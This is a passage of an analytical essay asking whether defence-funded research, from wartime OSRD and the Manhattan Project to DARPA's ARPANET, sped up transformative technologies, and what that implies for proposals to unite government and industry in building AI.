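# Does defence-funded research speed up transformative technologies? The historical record and what it implies for AI

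## The claim and how it can be tested

Defence-funded research is research and development that a military or weapons agency pays for, whoever performs it. In 2016 the US government spent $78 billion on it, over 57% of its total research and development spending, as the economists Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen report in an article for VoxEU. It is also the biggest part of public research spending in Britain and France. Supporters credit this money with jet engines, radar, computers, nuclear power, semiconductors, satellite navigation (GPS) and the internet. Most of these are transformative technologies, meaning that they changed how a whole economy works or how wars are fought.

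Many people reason that if defence funding produced the internet and the microchip sooner than markets would have, governments and companies should build advanced AI together. But defence funding may not have sped up those technologies by much, or it may have done so under conditions that don't apply to AI.

### What the advocates argue

The most prominent recent advocates are Alexander Karp and Nicholas Zamiska, the chief executive and head of corporate affairs of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to defence and intelligence agencies. Their book *The Technological Republic* (2025) traces the American software industry to a "radical and fraught partnership" between young technology companies and the US government. They write that for a time after the Second World War, Santa Clara County in California produced all of the US Navy's ballistic missiles. Fairchild, an early semiconductor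 maker, built reconnaissance equipment for the CIA's spy satellites. The US Air Force supported the psychologist Joseph Licklider's 1960 paper on how people and computers might work together. Two years later he joined the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), founded in 1958 as ARPA.

Then, in their telling, the state stopped pursuing breakthroughs on the scale of the atomic bomb, and Silicon Valley turned to shopping, advertising and photo-sharing. They propose "a union of the state and the software industry". For weapons, they specifically want a new version of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, to gain "exclusive control of the most sophisticated forms of AI for the battlefield" (quoted in The Nation, 2025). Palantir posted a 22-point summary of the book in April 2026, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that the post had drawn 32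 million views within days.

Palantir would obviously gain from such a union, so the argument should be checked against the history rather than dismissed. The larger difficulty is that the book combines several arguments. Much of it concerns what engineers choose to work on. In an extract for The Free Press, Karp and Zamiska also argue from deterrence, saying that American military supremacy has helped to keep the great powers from fighting one another. That argument is about which country holds a weapon first, and it could be right even if the union did nothing to speed up AI. The writer Tanner Greer, in The Scholar's Stage's *Book Notes*, adds that the two men call for closer alignment between industry and state without asking what political or economic arrangements would produce it.

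The economist Mariana Mazzucato tells a similar history for a different purpose. *The Entrepreneurial State* (Mazzucato, 2011) argued against the British government's spending cuts and described the state as a "lead investor" that pays for the riskiest phase of research, before business sees any potential. She wrote that none of the revolutions in computing, the internet or biotechnology "would have occurred without the leading role of the state". *The state is America’s biggest venture capitalist. Tesla and Solyndra prove it* (Mazzucato, 2026) extends this argument to AI, crediting DARPA with shaping the "direction and pace" of innovation. She wants the public to get a share of the profits in return. Her account also covers civilian bodies such as the National Science Foundation, so only part of her evidence concerns defence.

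Some of that evidence comes from the economist Vernon Ruttan. Nintil's *Is war necessary for economic growth?* points out that Mazzucato cites him in her book. Ruttan's own *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006) examined aircraft, nuclear power, computers, semiconductors, the internet and the space industries. He took the project on "with considerable reluctance", having overlooked the military's part in an earlier book even though it was "sitting there in plain sight". He concludes, more cautiously than Mazzucato, that each of the six industries would have been "substantially delayed" without military support, and one can at least try to measure a delay.

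Sceptics have three replies. The first is that military secrecy limits spillovers, the benefits of research to people who neither paid for it nor did it. The second is that public money may crowd out private research, because if specialised engineers are scarce, a defence contract mostly moves them from one employer to another. The third is that governments may get credit for inventions that would have been made anyway. *A Critique of Mazzucato's Entrepreneurial State* (Mingardi, 2015) makes a version of the third argument, that Mazzucato mistakes lucky by-products of defence spending for the results of deliberate policy. Mazzucato answers, in a profile published by the IMF (2020), that the US government spent billions on GPS long before Uber depended on it.

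Both can be right here. Defence funding could make GPS arrive sooner even if nobody at the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the present administration calls the Department of War) foresaw taxi apps. Mingardi's point about intentions therefore weakens the case for governments picking and steering technologies, but barely affects the claim about speed. He also quotes a remark that does bear on speed. The historian Price Fishback judged the military's role in the early internet "clearly sufficient" but "arguably" not necessary.

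### Four things a state can do

"Defence funding" covers at least four kinds of action, and they save time in different ways.

- The state can pay for open research, whose results anyone may use. DARPA's network ARPANET is the usual example. Private investors tend to avoid such work because they cannot keep competitors away from it. The software founder Klee Dienes, whom Haddad (2026), in *Funding the future*, interviewed, notes that venture capitalists ask every startup what its "moat" is, while a government often wants the opposite, a common standard.
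- It can buy early products, which is procurement. In the late 1940s Boeing's engineers doubted that first sales of a jet airliner would cover the cost of developing it. As Ruttan recounts, an Air Force contract for a jet tanker solved the problem, and the airliner became the Boeing 707.
- It can mobilise a whole field under one command, as the US Army did in the Manhattan Project. Such a programme gains time by taking first call on people and materials and by running in parallel the steps that a cautious firm would take one after another.
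- It can direct what private firms build, through conditions on money, legal orders or ownership. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 was a mild form. It offered about $53 billion to expand domestic chipmaking and research, and Mazzucato notes that recipients could not spend the money on share buybacks and that those with large projects had to share profits above a threshold.

State-industry integration is a standing arrangement in which government and firms share goals, staff, money, facilities or control, and it usually combines several of these. Success with one kind of government action is weak evidence for another. Karp and Zamiska's examples include a research grant (Air Force funding for a paper on computers by Licklider, a psychologist) and weapons purchases (the Navy's missiles), but their proposal for battlefield AI looks more like mobilisation. We can learn little from the grant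 about whether a government should run an AI programme.

### Measuring acceleration

Acceleration is the date a technology would have arrived without the programme minus the date it did arrive. Only the actual arrival date is on record, so any estimate of acceleration depends on a counterfactual date and has to allow for several ways events could have gone without the programme.

Take an invented case. A defence agency pays for a new kind of engine, which first runs in 1970. A civilian laboratory was working on the same idea. Without the agency, the laboratory would have succeeded in 1974 with probability p. Had it failed, the engine would have waited until 1990, when better materials would have made it easy for anyone. The gain is then four years in the first event and twenty in the second, and the average is

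expected acceleration = 4p + 20(1 − p) = 20 − 16p years.

| Chance that the civilian laboratory succeeds in 1974 | Expected acceleration |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20 years |
| 25% | 16 years |
| 50% | 12 years |
| 75% | 8 years |
| 90% | 5.6 years |
| 100% | 4 years |

Each ten-percentage-point increase in the rival's chance of success reduces the average gain credited to the programme by 1.6 years. Adding rivals also reduces it. If two independent laboratories each have an even chance, there is a 75% chance that at least one succeeds, and the average gain is eight years. With three laboratories, the chance rises to 87.5% and the average gain falls to six years. The eight-year figure is an average of two possible outcomes, a 75% chance of gaining four years and a 25% chance of gaining twenty.

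Advocates and sceptics disagree mostly about p. Advocates think it was low. Jenn Gustetic, who oversaw research funding at NASA, told Haddad that private investors will pay to reduce product and marketing risk but are "much less willing" to pay to reduce technical risk. If she is right, the civilian laboratory in the example would probably have run out of money. Sceptics think p was high, or would have been if the government had left the engineers in their existing jobs and the tax money with taxpayers.

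The strongest claims don't fit this arithmetic. Matthew Hersch, a historian of science at Harvard, told Haddad that without American government support the digital electronic computer "would not exist". Mazzucato's 2011 sentence has the same form. If there is even a small probability that a technology would never have arrived otherwise, the expected acceleration is infinite, which suggests a mistake in the reasoning. Hersch's reasons are that Allied bombing destroyed the German experiments, that Britain broke up its Colossus codebreaking machines in 1945, and that the Soviet Union could not make semiconductors in volume. These are good reasons to think that no other country was about to take over in 1945, but much weaker reasons to think that none would have done so by 1955 or 1965. Colossus is also evidence against the need for American money, but because it was a state project, it doesn't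 show that private firms would have managed alone.

Acceleration can also be negative. An article from IEEE-USA, the American arm of an engineers' professional body, gives the transistor as an example. Bell Laboratories began looking for a solid-state amplifier in 1936, moved its people to other projects from 1939, resumed in 1945 and had a working transistor in December 1947. The article speculates that uninterrupted work might have produced one in 1941, which would make the acceleration minus six years. This assumes that nothing learned during the war helped. But the example shows why the counterfactual has to include what the researchers would otherwise have been doing.

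### Four traps in reading the record

**Looking only at successes.** In *Higgs on Government Programs and Economic Growth*, a 2006 review of Ruttan's book, Higgs objected that Ruttan seemed to have picked his cases because he already knew that government had mattered in them. Mingardi points out that public spending in Western democracies rose from about 10% of national income to more than 40% during the twentieth century, so it would be odd if none of that money had been spent near an important invention. The invented engine shows the size of the error. Suppose that only one such programme in four works and that the failures change nothing. An expected gain of eight years per success is then two years per programme, which is the figure that matters to someone deciding whether to start another. Mazzucato does count failures. In 2009 the US government guaranteed loans of $465 million to Tesla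 and $500 million to the solar firm Solyndra, which went bankrupt two years later, and she treats the pair as an investor's portfolio. That is a fair way to argue, provided that every investment in the portfolio is counted.

**Ignoring parallel inventors** can exaggerate the effect of defence funding, because rivals stop once somebody succeeds and their unfinished work drops out of the histories. Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages online, is a rare case in which both the defence researchers and their civilian rivals succeeded. According to IEEE-USA, mathematicians at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ invented it first, but the government kept it secret until 1997. Whitfield Diffie, Martin Hellman and Ralph Merkle invented it independently, for civilian use, in 1976, so the defence research did not bring forward its public arrival. Had GCHQ published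 at once, it might now have the credit for internet commerce, and few people would know how close civilians had been to inventing the method themselves.

Defence funding can change the direction of research without changing its overall speed. If fifty engineers move from medical scanners to radar, radar comes sooner and scanners come later. The total pace of invention rises only if the programme adds something, for instance by training new people or by leading firms to do more research of their own, an effect known as crowding in. Moretti and his co-authors explain that crowding in can happen when public money covers fixed costs such as a laboratory, which makes further projects worthwhile for a firm, or when it helps firms that cannot borrow. Their own data support the effect. Defence funding can also steer a technology in a poor direction. Computer-controlled machine tools began in the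 United States as a military venture, and according to IEEE-USA, dependence on aerospace contracts distorted their development until Japanese makers took the lead. Karp and Zamiska's complaint about photo-sharing apps is also about direction. Even if they are entirely right, it does not follow that a closer tie with the Pentagon speeds up invention overall.

**Confusing faster invention with faster military adoption.** Some of the most striking stories in this debate are about armed forces that failed to buy technology already on sale. Dessauer repeats two of them in *America's Discontent with Democracy*, a review of *The Technological Republic*. In the first, American fighter jets in the first Gulf War had no two-way radios because purchasing rules blocked a $20 commercial device. In the second, $30 million jets flew over Iraq a decade later without basic GPS navigation. Better purchasing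 rules would have put radios in cockpits sooner, but they could not have sped up the invention of radio. An event can even delay a technology's invention while speeding up its adoption, as IEEE-USA concludes the Second World War did with the transistor.

### The questions for each case

Four questions follow from all this.

1. What did the state pay for, and what share of the work did it pay for?
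2. How did the money take effect: through open research, early purchases, mobilisation, direction of private firms, or some mixture?
3. What would probably have happened without it? The answer depends on who else was working on the problem, how close they were, and whether the programme hired their people. It also depends on which arrival counts: the first working device, the first affordable product or the first military use.
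4. Does the case carry over to AI? Even a sympathetic account of Mazzucato's argument in UnHerd allows that DARPA's part in the digital economy may have been unique. And AI starts from a different position. In most of the famous cases, advocates can at least argue that no private rival stood ready. Today, as Haddad notes, private laboratories do the leading work in AI, which puts p close to one before any new programme begins.

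## The Second World War research effort and the atomic bomb

Before 1940 the US government paid for very little research outside agriculture. Universities relied on money from foundations and industry, and many academics disliked the idea of public funding because they feared for their freedom. At the height of the war the government was funding the research behind nearly one in eight US patents. The country has never come closer to mobilising its whole scientific workforce. The Manhattan Project, which some people now want to repeat for AI, was one part of that effort.

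### How the research effort worked

In June 1940 Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution of Washington, took President Roosevelt a proposal to put civilian scientists to work on weapons. Roosevelt agreed, and a year later he enlarged Bush's committee into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). According to *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, by the economists Gross and Sampat (2022), OSRD contracted its research out to universities and firms, which was a radical step at the time. It spent $536 million in all, or more than $9 billion in 2022 dollars. Ten universities received 61.5% of the money, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) alone received 23%. The ten largest company contractors received 12.5%.

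An OSRD contract set out a problem and a date for a final report, and left the method to the researchers. It might run for only six months, on the understanding that OSRD would extend it if the work went well. Contractors usually started work under a letter of intent, weeks or months before anyone signed the contract.

Patents caused more trouble, because the first contracts let the government decide who would own any invention, and several companies refused to sign. OSRD gave way and usually let firms keep their patents in return for a free licence for defence purposes. Irvin Stewart, the agency's secretary, explained that the companies saw much of the research as close to their regular work, and some of the inventions as ones they might have made later anyway. OSRD could speed up those inventions, but it could not claim that they would never have existed without its support.

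Bush's staff also worked closely with the people who would use the equipment. Many projects began in meetings between specialists and officers who knew the problem from the field. OSRD later sent scientists to the front, because soldiers who tested a new device on their own often misused it or drew the wrong conclusions.

OSRD set up central laboratories at universities for problems that were hard to divide among many contractors. The Radiation Laboratory at MIT began work on radar in November 1940 with about 20 scientists and grew to nearly 4,000 people. After the war MIT claimed that five years of work had advanced the field by 25, an acceleration of twenty years, but it was judging its own laboratory. According to a study for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015), Britain, Germany, Japan and the United States were all developing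 radar by the early 1930s. The key component of the American programme, a generator of short radio waves called the cavity magnetron, came from Britain in 1940. OSRD probably sped up microwave radar a good deal, but radar itself would have existed without it, mostly thanks to other military programmes.

Penicillin fits the advocates' claim better. Alexander Fleming found in 1929 that a mould could stop bacteria growing, and an Oxford team purified the active substance ten years later, but the team could not make enough of it in wartime Britain to test it on people. In 1941 Howard Florey, one of its leaders, took the problem to the United States. OSRD brought reluctant drug companies together, negotiated antitrust waivers so that they could cooperate, helped them to get scarce equipment and organised the clinical trials. The companies paid for their own work on production. Monthly output rose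 from 40 million units in 1942, enough to treat about 40 patients, to nearly 650 billion in June 1945, enough for about 650,000. The state seems to have saved time mainly by coordinating firms and guaranteeing demand. OSRD also backed a search for synthetic penicillin, but this failed during the war and may have slowed the expansion of production, since a synthetic drug would have made the companies' new plants worthless.

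This work drew on a limited pool of people, and talent was harder to find than money. By October 1941, before the United States had entered the war, OSRD research already involved 78% of the country's top physicists and 52% of its top chemists. Sceptics expect defence research to crowd out other research in these conditions, and the interrupted search for the transistor at Bell Laboratories may be an example.

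### Did the effects last?

Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, measured what the spending left behind. They transcribed the records of more than 2,200 OSRD contracts and matched the resulting patents with the US patent record for 1930 to 1970. They compared clusters, meaning one field of technology in one county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the home of MIT. For each cluster they calculated the share of patents from 1941 to 1948 that OSRD had funded. In Middlesex communications it was 45.5%. They then estimated

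ln(patents) = βₜ × ln(OSRD share) + cluster effect + year effect + error,

with a separate β for each year. The cluster effect takes out permanent differences between places and fields, and the year effect takes out national booms and slumps. The β for a given year then shows how far heavily funded clusters had pulled away from lightly funded ones since 1930.

Until 1940, clusters that would later get a lot of OSRD money were growing at the same rate as those that would get little. Patenting in the heavily funded clusters jumped during the war, fell back and then took off in the 1950s. By 1970, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year than clusters without OSRD funding, and one estimate for the top quarter is 60%. In Middlesex, communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, dropped to their old level, and by 1965 were at more than ten times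 the pre-war figure.

The five-year programme still mattered 25 years later, and continued government funding of the same places during the Cold War does not seem to explain why. Gross and Sampat found about the same effect in clusters that received a lot of government research money after the war and in clusters that received little. The growth came from a wide mix of firms, including new ones, local ones that moved in from other fields and distant ones that shifted their research to the cluster. OSRD's own contractors and patents that cited OSRD patents did not account for most of it. The dominant patent holder in each cluster lost ground to the others. Gross and Sampat conclude that the wartime money had brought together enough people, firms and institutions for growth to sustain itself.

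This is good evidence that mobilisation changed where Americans invented things and what they invented, but much weaker evidence that they invented more. Suppose two clusters each produce 100 patents a year and OSRD funds one. If inventors then move until the funded cluster produces 120 patents and the other 80, the funded cluster is 50% ahead although the total is still 200. Lightly funded clusters did decline after the war, and Gross and Sampat write that invention moving to the heavily funded ones may have widened the gap or even driven it.

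They partly check this by comparing countries. In the fields that OSRD had funded most, patenting rose over 50% more in the United States after the war than in Britain and France, after allowing for each country's general trend. So the gains around Boston cannot all be patenting that moved there from other American counties in the same fields. It could still have moved from other fields in the United States, or from Europe.

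The study also gives no reason to think that money alone can create a centre of invention, because the whole effect comes from counties that were already among the top 5% for patenting in the 1930s. OSRD chose its contractors for their ability, so the chosen clusters might have boomed anyway. Parallel trends make this less likely but cannot rule it out, because a post-war boom in electronics need not have been visible in 1930s patents. Patent counts also do not show when any particular technology would otherwise have arrived. To estimate the speed-up in years, we need a single technology that rivals were also pursuing, and the atomic bomb is the best wartime example.

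### The Manhattan Project, step by step

In December 1938 the German scientists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium nucleus. By the end of 1939 physicists around the world had published over a hundred papers on the subject. The principle of a bomb was therefore public before any government had spent much money on it. When a nucleus splits, it releases energy and neutrons, the neutrons split more nuclei, and in enough of the right material this chain reaction becomes an explosion.

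Uranium-235, the isotope needed for a uranium bomb, was very hard to obtain because it makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is chemically almost identical to the rest.

The American government was slow to start. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist who had fled Germany, feared a German bomb and persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter to Roosevelt. Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee in October 1939, and the Army gave it $6,000 for experiments. The decisive work came from Britain. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees whom the British had kept away from radar as security risks, found in February 1940 that a bomb would need far less uranium than most people assumed. A British committee code-named MAUD took up their work. Its July 1941 report concluded that a bomb was feasible, estimated the cost and described the weapon.

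The British sent the MAUD papers to Washington and heard nothing. When the physicist Mark Oliphant visited in August 1941, he discovered that Lyman Briggs, the chairman of the Uranium Committee, had locked the papers in his safe. Oliphant lobbied Bush and other scientists. On 9 October Bush explained the findings to Roosevelt, who told him to proceed. In its first two years, US government sponsorship did little to speed up fission research.

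The work then moved quickly. By May 1942 scientists had five candidate methods of making bomb material, but nobody knew which would work on an industrial scale. Three separated uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, using centrifuges, magnets or diffusion through a porous barrier. The other two used reactors, one built with graphite and one with heavy water, to turn ordinary uranium into plutonium, which can also be used in a bomb. OSRD pursued all five, and its leaders proposed building pilot plants before anyone had proved a method.

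Backing several methods at once saves time because at least one is more likely to work by a given date. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five methods had a 40% chance of working by 1945, and that the chances were independent. A programme that backed one method would have a 60% chance of failing, compared with about 8% (0.6⁵) for a programme that backed all five. The second programme might also build four plants that turn out to be useless. A private company would rarely accept that risk, but a government that fears losing a war might.

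The Chicago group achieved the first controlled chain reaction on 2 December 1942. Its reactor would have taken 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb, so the remaining problem was producing it at scale. OSRD dropped work on the centrifuge and heavy water during 1943, and on 1 May it handed its contracts to the Army's Manhattan Project under General Leslie Groves. OSRD had committed $19 million to fission. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, nearly four times OSRD's total spending, and employed roughly 130,000 people at its peak. Most of the money went on the huge plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State, which private contractors built and ran. Scientists at Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the weapon, froze research in March 1945 to concentrate on assembly, and tested the first bomb on 16 July.

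### How many years did it save?

If the Manhattan Project counts as a success for defence-funded research, the German and Japanese bomb programmes should count as failures. Germany had a head start as the first country with an office for the military uses of fission, and in the winter of 1941–42 its programme and the American one had spent similar sums and reached similar results. But German army officials decided in 1942 that nobody could build a bomb during the war, and kept the work in the laboratory. When Germany surrendered in May 1945, its scientists had not achieved a chain reaction. The study for the Office of the Secretary of Defense attributes the failure chiefly to a lack of industrial resources in the middle of a long war, and also to Hitler's indifference and some bad luck, including a reactor that exploded in Leipzig. Japan's army and navy ran separate programmes that never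 employed more than 20 or 30 researchers at a time.

So Germany would not have had a bomb in 1945 even without the Manhattan Project. The next candidate to build one first is the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the Americans. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had given Soviet agents the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet weapon was close to a copy. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet programme one or two years. On that estimate, the Soviet test would otherwise have come in 1950 or 1951, so the Manhattan Project brought the bomb forward by five or six years.

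Even that is probably too low. Without the Manhattan Project, Soviet scientists would have had neither the stolen drawings nor the knowledge that a bomb worked. Stalin, who ordered an all-out programme only after Hiroshima, would also have had less reason to fund one. But the Cold War might well have led the United States, Britain or the Soviet Union to start a bomb programme by the late 1940s anyway. The Americans took less than four years from Roosevelt's decision to the test, and the Soviets took four from Stalin's order, so the arrival date depended mostly on when a government decided to fund the work. A reasonable guess is that the Manhattan Project brought the bomb forward by five to ten years.

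Every rival in this comparison was also a state, and no company was trying to build a bomb, so the case does not show whether governments develop technology faster than markets do. Nuclear power would be a fairer test, and the war both helped and hindered it. The war effort produced the first reactors and a uranium-processing industry. But the MAUD Committee judged that a power reactor was not worth pursuing until the war was over, and Oliphant urged the Americans to put the bomb ahead of submarine engines.

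### Why mobilisation worked here

The physics of the bomb was largely known. In late 1941 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235 and that bombs might be available in quantity within three or four years, which proved about right. James Conant, who helped Bush run OSRD, thought the time for basic research was before a crisis. In an emergency, he wrote, "the basic knowledge at hand had to be turned to good account".

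The project also had a definite end product, whose success was easy to judge, and a single customer, the government. This made contracts simple. The chemical company Du Pont took part without profit or patent rights, while the companies that refused OSRD's early terms had commercial products to protect. David Mowery and two other economists have argued, as Gross and Sampat recount, that the Manhattan Project is a poor model for climate research because clean energy has to suit many users with different needs. Gross and Sampat largely agree, and suggest that OSRD, with its many projects and customers, is often the better comparison.

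Finally, the war gave officials powers they lacked in peacetime. Veterans of the project said Congress's normal spending limits would have made the bomb impossible. The Soviet state had such powers permanently and also built a bomb quickly, though it later fell behind in computing.

AI partly meets the first of these conditions, since developers know that more training compute tends to produce more capable models. It lacks the others, because it has an enormous private market, its users want many different things from it, and nobody can say what the finished product would be. A government might still gain time by paying for power stations and data centres, as the US government did by paying for Oak Ridge. But it would have to compete for staff and chips with companies that are already spending heavily, which Groves never had to do.

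### What the scientists lost

Szilard had helped to start the American programme because he feared a German bomb. By June 1945 Germany had surrendered, the programme was about to succeed, and Szilard was trying to influence what the government did with the bomb. He and six other scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, in a group chaired by the physicist James Franck, signed a secret report. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) opposed a surprise attack on Japan and proposed a demonstration "on the desert or a barren island" before representatives of the United Nations. The signatories argued that other countries would not trust America to negotiate a ban if it used the bomb without warning.

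The Franck Report argued that if a ban on nuclear weapons was hopeless, the United States should reveal the bomb as late as possible, because rivals who had to guess whether it worked would join the race more slowly. It estimated that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American lead, and the Soviet Union took four.

The Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson, had in effect decided against them before they finished writing. On 1 June it concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Stimson and his advisers were not persuaded by the Chicago scientists' case, according to Arms Control Wonk (2011). One of those advisers was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, so this was partly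 a disagreement among scientists. Franck's group may have been wrong about Japan, since nobody knows whether a demonstration would have ended the war, but the Carnegie Endowment (2005) judged their warning about the spread of nuclear weapons prescient.

The scientists could not press their case in public because the report was secret. Military censors even altered its text. Franck and colleagues had written that the decision "should not be left to military tacticians alone", but a censor reworded this to remove the mention of tacticians. A censor also inked out a whole sentence just after the passage explaining that they had built the bomb so fast because they feared Germany.

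## The ARPANET and the internet

The ARPANET was a computer network that DARPA began building in 1969. It was the first large network to use packet switching, which is still how data moves across the internet. Several of its engineers went on to design the internet's protocols, the rules computers follow to exchange data. Advocates of defence-funded research cite the ARPANET more often than any other case.

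The programme was almost the opposite of the Manhattan Project. It was unclassified, the researchers published nearly everything, and DARPA spent perhaps 3% as much on it, even before adjusting for inflation.

### How DARPA's computing office worked

In 1962 Jack Ruina, DARPA's director, hired Licklider to run what became the Information Processing Techniques Office. The Pentagon wanted better command and control, the systems that bring commanders information and carry their orders. Licklider's aims were much broader. Most computer users at the time handed in punched cards and waited for the results, but he wanted them to work with the machine directly. *A Brief History of the Internet* (Leiner, Cerf and colleagues, 1999) describes memos he wrote in August 1962, shortly before he joined DARPA, about a "Galactic Network" that would let anyone reach data and programs anywhere. Most of the paper's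 authors helped to build the internet, so their account is well informed but not neutral.

Licklider funded people more than projects. According to *DARPA Internet Development*, he supported Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Alan Perlis at Carnegie Tech, John McCarthy at Stanford, Douglas Engelbart at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) and a large computing project at MIT. Some of this was early AI research. The office supported the same few groups for years, and his successors Ivan Sutherland, Robert Taylor and Lawrence Roberts continued this approach.

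DARPA could work like this because it stood apart from the armed services. It had no laboratories and did not have to meet requirements written by the Army, Navy or Air Force. A programme manager with an idea needed to convince only the head of the office and the agency's director, as Van Atta explains in *Fifty Years of Innovation and Discovery*. Taylor later recalled that in 1966 he got the first $1 million for the ARPANET after talking to the director for about twenty minutes. The agency still has only about a hundred programme managers and their supervisors, most of whom stay three to five years, according to Windham and Van Atta's *Introduction* to a book on DARPA.

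The office also had some luck, because DARPA soon lost its first big task, space, to NASA. Van Atta quotes Herbert York, DARPA's first chief scientist, as saying that losing it was "what left room for all the other things", including the internet.

The same agency also had expensive failures. Windham and Van Atta describe AGILE, a decade-long programme to support the war in Vietnam, as badly managed and amateurish. Much later, DARPA worked with the Army to develop robots and other systems for ground combat. The Pentagon cancelled that programme after spending about $20 billion, hundreds of times the cost of the ARPANET.

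### How packet switching works

A telephone call in the 1960s tied up a line for as long as it lasted. This suited conversation, but someone at a computer terminal would send a short burst of data and then stop to think, leaving the line idle most of the time. In 1965 Roberts, then at MIT, helped connect a computer in Massachusetts to one in California over an ordinary dial-up line. The computers worked together well, but the telephone system was "totally inadequate for the job", as Leiner and colleagues put it.

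With packet switching, many users share the same lines. The firm that built the ARPANET described the steps in Bolt Beranek and Newman's *A History of the ARPANET* (1981), which it wrote for DARPA:

1. A computer passed a message of up to about 8,000 bits to a small computer beside it, called an Interface Message Processor (IMP).
2. The IMP cut the message into packets of up to about 1,000 bits and put the destination address on each.
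3. It calculated a check number from the contents of each packet, attached it, and sent the packet to a neighbouring IMP along the route that it estimated to be fastest.
4. The neighbour repeated the calculation. If the numbers matched, it acknowledged the packet and passed it on. If they didn't, it stayed silent, and the first IMP sent the packet again.
5. The last IMP put the message back together and delivered it.

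Short packets also save time. The ARPANET's lines carried 50,000 bits a second, so a 1,000-bit packet crossed a line in 0.02 seconds and an 8,000-bit message needed 0.16 seconds. If the message had to cross three lines in a row and each IMP waited for all of it before passing it on, delivery would take 3 × 0.16 = 0.48 seconds. When the IMPs forward packets separately, the early ones cross the second line while later ones are still crossing the first. The last of the eight packets then arrives after (8 + 2) × 0.02 = 0.20 seconds, ignoring queues and processing time.

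### From four computers to a public network

In July 1968 DARPA invited firms to bid for the contract to build the IMPs. Twelve bid, and Bolt Beranek and Newman, a research firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, won. The Good Science Project notes that such a firm could take on a long building project that would not have suited a university laboratory. After reading the specification, Severo Ornstein, one of the firm's engineers, told his boss that they could probably build it, "but I can't see what one would want such a thing for". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Beginning, There Was Arpanet* describes the remark as a famously bad prediction. The remark is also some evidence that private demand was weak, since Ornstein knew more about computers than almost any possible customer.

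The firm installed the first IMP at the University of California, Los Angeles, in September 1969. In October a computer there sent the first message to one at SRI. The network had four sites by the end of the year, 29 by August 1972 and 57 by July 1975. Many communications engineers remained sceptical until October 1972, when DARPA's contractors ran the network for several days in a Washington hotel and let visitors try it. Email also arrived in 1972 and soon became the network's most popular use, although nobody had planned the network around it.

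Estimates of the ARPANET's cost differ. In the email discussion *Amount of funding from ARPA?*, Press (2009) gave $25 million, from an official review of DARPA's projects, while Cerf (2009) guessed $50–70 million for the network's whole life, from 1969 to about 1990. Press then accepted that the lower figure must have left some things out.

Bortzmeyer (2026) points out in *A history of the Arpanet* that the ARPANET differed from the internet in more than size. Its protocol could not address a computer on any other network, and it relied on the IMPs to deliver everything. These limits became a problem when Robert Kahn arrived at DARPA in 1972 and worked on sending packets by radio. DARPA wanted mobile networks that would work on a battlefield, as Defense Media Network's *A DARPA Perspective on the Development of the Internet* explains. A radio link can lose packets whenever an enemy jams it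 or a vehicle enters a tunnel.

In 1973 Kahn asked Vinton Cerf, then at Stanford, to help him design a protocol that would work across any mixture of networks. They made the computers at each end responsible for checking for lost data, so the networks in between did not have to deliver every packet. The design became TCP/IP, in which IP handles the addressing and forwarding of packets, and TCP resends any that are lost and puts them all in order. DARPA paid teams at Stanford, Bolt Beranek and Newman and University College London to write separate versions, and within about a year the three versions could exchange data.

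In 1975, DARPA passed the ARPANET to the Defense Communications Agency, which ran the Pentagon's working networks. The Pentagon adopted TCP/IP as a standard in 1980, and on 1 January 1983 every computer on the ARPANET had to switch to it.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency, then took the lead. In 1985 it chose TCP/IP for NSFNET, a network for all of American higher education, and spent $200 million on the programme from 1986 to 1995. The military closed the ARPANET in 1990. In 1995 the NSF shut down its own long-distance backbone and left the traffic to private carriers.

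### The nuclear-war story

The popular story that DARPA built the ARPANET to keep American communications working after a nuclear attack comes from separate work at RAND, a research organisation that received much of its funding from the US Air Force. In the early 1960s Paul Baran, an engineer there, designed a network with no central exchange, but it was never built. Each station would have had links to several others, so messages could take another route if bombs destroyed part of the network. *Nuclear survivability* (Bellovin, 2005) reports that Willis Ware, who helped to manage RAND, wrote that the network's only purpose was to get out "the go-code", the order to launch. Baran also wanted survivors to be able to communicate so that they could rebuild.

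DARPA's engineers had the more ordinary problem that research centres across the country kept writing programs that already existed elsewhere. A program for one maker's computer would not run on another's, and DARPA estimated in 1969 that the resulting duplication more than doubled what the country spent on software. A network would let a researcher in Utah use a program on a computer in Los Angeles without rewriting it. Leiner and colleagues therefore write that the nuclear story was "never true of the ARPANET", but that later work on linking networks did aim to make them survive heavy losses.

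But DARPA's leaders did have military reasons for funding the network. Stephen Lukasik, its director in the early 1970s, gave nuclear survivability as one of his reasons, as Crocker (2019) reports in *When the words Internet was design to survive a nuclear war appeared*. *ARPANET Management Study* (Baran, Caulkins and colleagues, 1974) also included better military communications among the original aims. Officials may have given different audiences different reasons, as a participant suggests in *ARPAnet and nuclear survivability*.

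The Pentagon accepted a loose military justification for the ARPANET and let computer scientists build something they wanted themselves. If DARPA had instead built the network to a military specification, its success would support the idea that armies should direct technology.

### Would packet networks have come anyway?

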